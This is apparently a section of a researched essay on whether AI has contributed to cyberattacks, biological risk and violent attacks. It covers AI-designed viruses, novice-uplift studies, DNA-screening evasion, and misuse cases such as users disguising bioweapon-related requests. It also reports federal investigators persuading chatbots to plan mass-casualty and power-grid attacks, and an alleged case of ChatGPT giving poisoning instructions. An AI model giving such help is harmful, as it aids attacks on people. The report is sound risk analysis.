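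By far the largest sum was the $6.3 billion that thieves took from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. AI played a limited part. The attackers got in by ordinary deception. One engineer downloaded a doctored tool, and another took part in a fake job interview and ran a "coding test" that infected his computer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they then used that computer, together with an AI tool belonging to Binance, to take over the systems of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. The thieves had spent five months getting into employees' computers before they used the AI tool, and they might well have reached the two colleagues' systems without it. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised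 to cover its customers' losses.

None of the published accounts of these attacks mentions a death, but deaths from cyberattacks can take a long time to come to light. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and about a year passed before one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has suggested that those criminals needed AI. Most of the AI-assisted attacks described here are only a few months old, and in many of them the victims' names are still secret, so a similar death could have happened without anyone yet linking it to an attack.

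## Has AI created new biology, and has it helped anyone to kill?

The biological part of Schmidt's forecast took longer to come true than the part about software. In September 2025, scientists reported that AI had designed working viruses that do not exist in nature, though these infect only bacteria. No biological attack is known to have relied on AI, although Anthropic says it has blocked research that could have led to weapons. Attackers have consulted chatbots before shootings and bombings, but in the best-known cases the chatbot probably did not change how many people died.

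### New viruses and a disputed enzyme

The viruses came from researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Their Evo models work much like the model behind a chatbot, but learned from DNA instead of text, so they write genomes. Designing a genome is harder than designing a single protein because many genes have to work together. Evo 2 had already produced designs for a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes, but McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that nobody had assembled or tested them.

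This time the researchers did. They started from ΦX174, a small virus that kills the gut bacterium E. coli, and used the models to generate about 700,000 candidate genomes. They picked 285 to build, and 16 became working viruses, according to Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*. Some of the 16 attacked E. coli more effectively than ΦX174 does. Combinations of the new viruses also overcame two strains of bacteria that had resisted viruses like the original, Drug Target Review reports, so they might eventually help to treat infections.

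The new viruses can't infect people, because they enter cells by attaching to surface molecules that particular bacteria have and human cells don't. Evo's developers also kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. That precaution is sensible but could be undone, since anyone can download the models and train them further.

People chose which virus to imitate and which designs to build, but AI wrote the genomes, and 16 of them worked in laboratory tests. This is enough evidence for Schmidt's claim that AI would discover new biology.

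A more famous discovery is less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found an unknown piece of molecular machinery in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of the model searched a DNA database for 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One of these had a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside a known type of enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), nobody knows what the new system does or has shown that it edits anything.

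Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found it. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

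Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two. If he is right, Claude rediscovered something one laboratory already knew about. That would still be impressive, but a weaker example of new biology than the Evo viruses.

Neither discovery is much use to someone who wants to kill people. Help with making a known virus, such as the 1918 influenza that Schmidt mentioned to PBS, would be more useful to them.

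### Can AI help a beginner to make a virus?

AI models have done very well on written tests. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22%. The model beat 94% of the virologists, a result cited in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

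Developers still use the test, but their scores are not always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions but leaves out 172 of them because they require images. It also cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use the information AI models provide. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a set of difficult problems to solve at a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

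The study was small, with ten people taking the written tests and 47 doing the programming tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the beginners look better by comparison. But the effect was large, and AI models working alone often did even better, so the beginners were evidently not getting everything they could from them.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site put 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly chose about half of them to use the leading AI models without the usual biological safety filters, and gave the others only the internet. Using a harmless virus, the participants worked on separate tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77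 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Such knowledgeable models helped so little partly because helping a beginner in the lab is different from answering test questions. Experts write those questions in technical language and include the information needed to answer them. A beginner may not know what has gone wrong, what to ask, or whether the answer is any good. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that an expert is more likely to notice. Some skills are also easier to learn by copying someone than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

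So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real benefit of AI to beginners. The organisers had planned for about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. With the numbers they got, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

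In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate how much the need for hands-on skill limits who can make biological weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. Virology requires different skills, but the trial gives their argument some support, because 55% of the participants without AI managed to grow human cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor.

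The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into virologists by the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about AI in December 2026, and almost no evidence about how AI might help trained scientists, who can spot a model's mistakes.

### DNA orders and companies' safeguards

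Someone who wants to build a virus will usually need to order DNA, and many of the companies that make it check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers, including Eric Horvitz, reported in the journal *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the checking software often missed them. They did this on computers and made none of the proteins. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the repaired software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

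People should respond to a newly discovered flaw this way, much as security researchers do with zero-days. But a fix protects only those who install it, and US law at the time did not require DNA companies to check orders.

AI companies have added barriers of their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in weapons development. Anthropic called this a precaution, prompted by the model's improving results on its tests. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm but would act as though it could. Both companies use automated monitors to detect and block dangerous biological requests, and can ban the people who make them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had strengthened the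 biological safeguards in its latest models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

It is hard to say how well these barriers work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards, but only 11% used Claude Opus 4, so the finding is mostly about older protections. A company's monitoring also doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers, a kind of model Schmidt was worried about in 2024.

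### How likely is a large epidemic?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, with estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The estimates covered any human-caused epidemic, including an accidental one, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years those figures come to about 3% and 14%. The experts thought that compulsory checks on DNA orders, together with safeguards on companies' own models, would bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%.

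Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to beat people at the virology test until after 2030, but it already had, according to a TIME article that WISH Pittsburgh republished. This makes the higher figure more relevant than they realised, but it also makes them less convincing as judges of AI. Nobody has a track record of predicting man-made epidemics, so the fivefold increase is probably more informative than either percentage.

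*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a second estimate, for attacks by one person acting alone. It assumes that AI helps an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them to plan an attack. The yearly risk of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1%. That averages 12,000 extra deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year more than a million people might.

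Active Site's trial found no sign of an increase that large. But its margin of error extends to roughly ten percentage points, so it can't quite rule one out, even for the simpler virus it used.

### Has anyone tried?

The closest public evidence of biological misuse comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five biological cases among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic banned accounts in response. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that some of the cases had links to Iran, which Schmidt had named in 2025 as a possible culprit in a biological attack.

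One user asked for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya spread more easily and evade the immune system. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. It would be odd for a secret weapons programme to write a grant application, and scientists sometimes do this kind of work to prepare for natural outbreaks. But a government could fund weapons research through its ordinary science budget.

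Anthropic admits that these cases are hard to judge. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody announces that they want "to build a biological weapon to kill everybody". The company says it erred on the side of caution, so some of the five may have been innocent.

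The cases are evidence that people whom Anthropic distrusts want AI's help with risky biology. Nothing published about them points to a finished weapon or a death. The cases also suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to beginners. The users seem to have been scientists, and Active Site's trial did not measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory experience.

One alleged crime was on a much smaller scale. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI because, he says, ChatGPT gave his estranged wife detailed instructions for poisoning him. He survived, and the police have investigated. These are one side's allegations.

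### Shootings and bombings

Attackers have used chatbots more often in violence that involves neither biology nor hacking. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*Tell me how to make a bomb*, 2026).

On 1 January 2025 a US special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He had years of training and could have found the same information with a search engine, so the attack would almost certainly have happened without ChatGPT.

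The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May is a harder case. The bomb killed the bomber and injured four other people. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. But he also had a human accomplice, who prosecutors said supplied chemicals. He would probably have attacked without AI, though perhaps with a weaker bomb.

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The shooting required no technical help. ChatGPT might have encouraged the attacker, but that is hard to establish. The clearer failure was that OpenAI did not report the warning sign.

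AI may have made more difference in areas that get less attention. ICCT cites Cambridge University research in which militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful. The militants may have exaggerated, and the research does not link any particular death to AI. But if they were telling the truth, chatbots have probably already contributed to deaths that nobody has counted.

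Chatbots also can't be relied on to refuse harmful requests. In a test reported in November 2026, US federal investigators posed as ordinary members of the public and persuaded four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid (Meyer, 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*).
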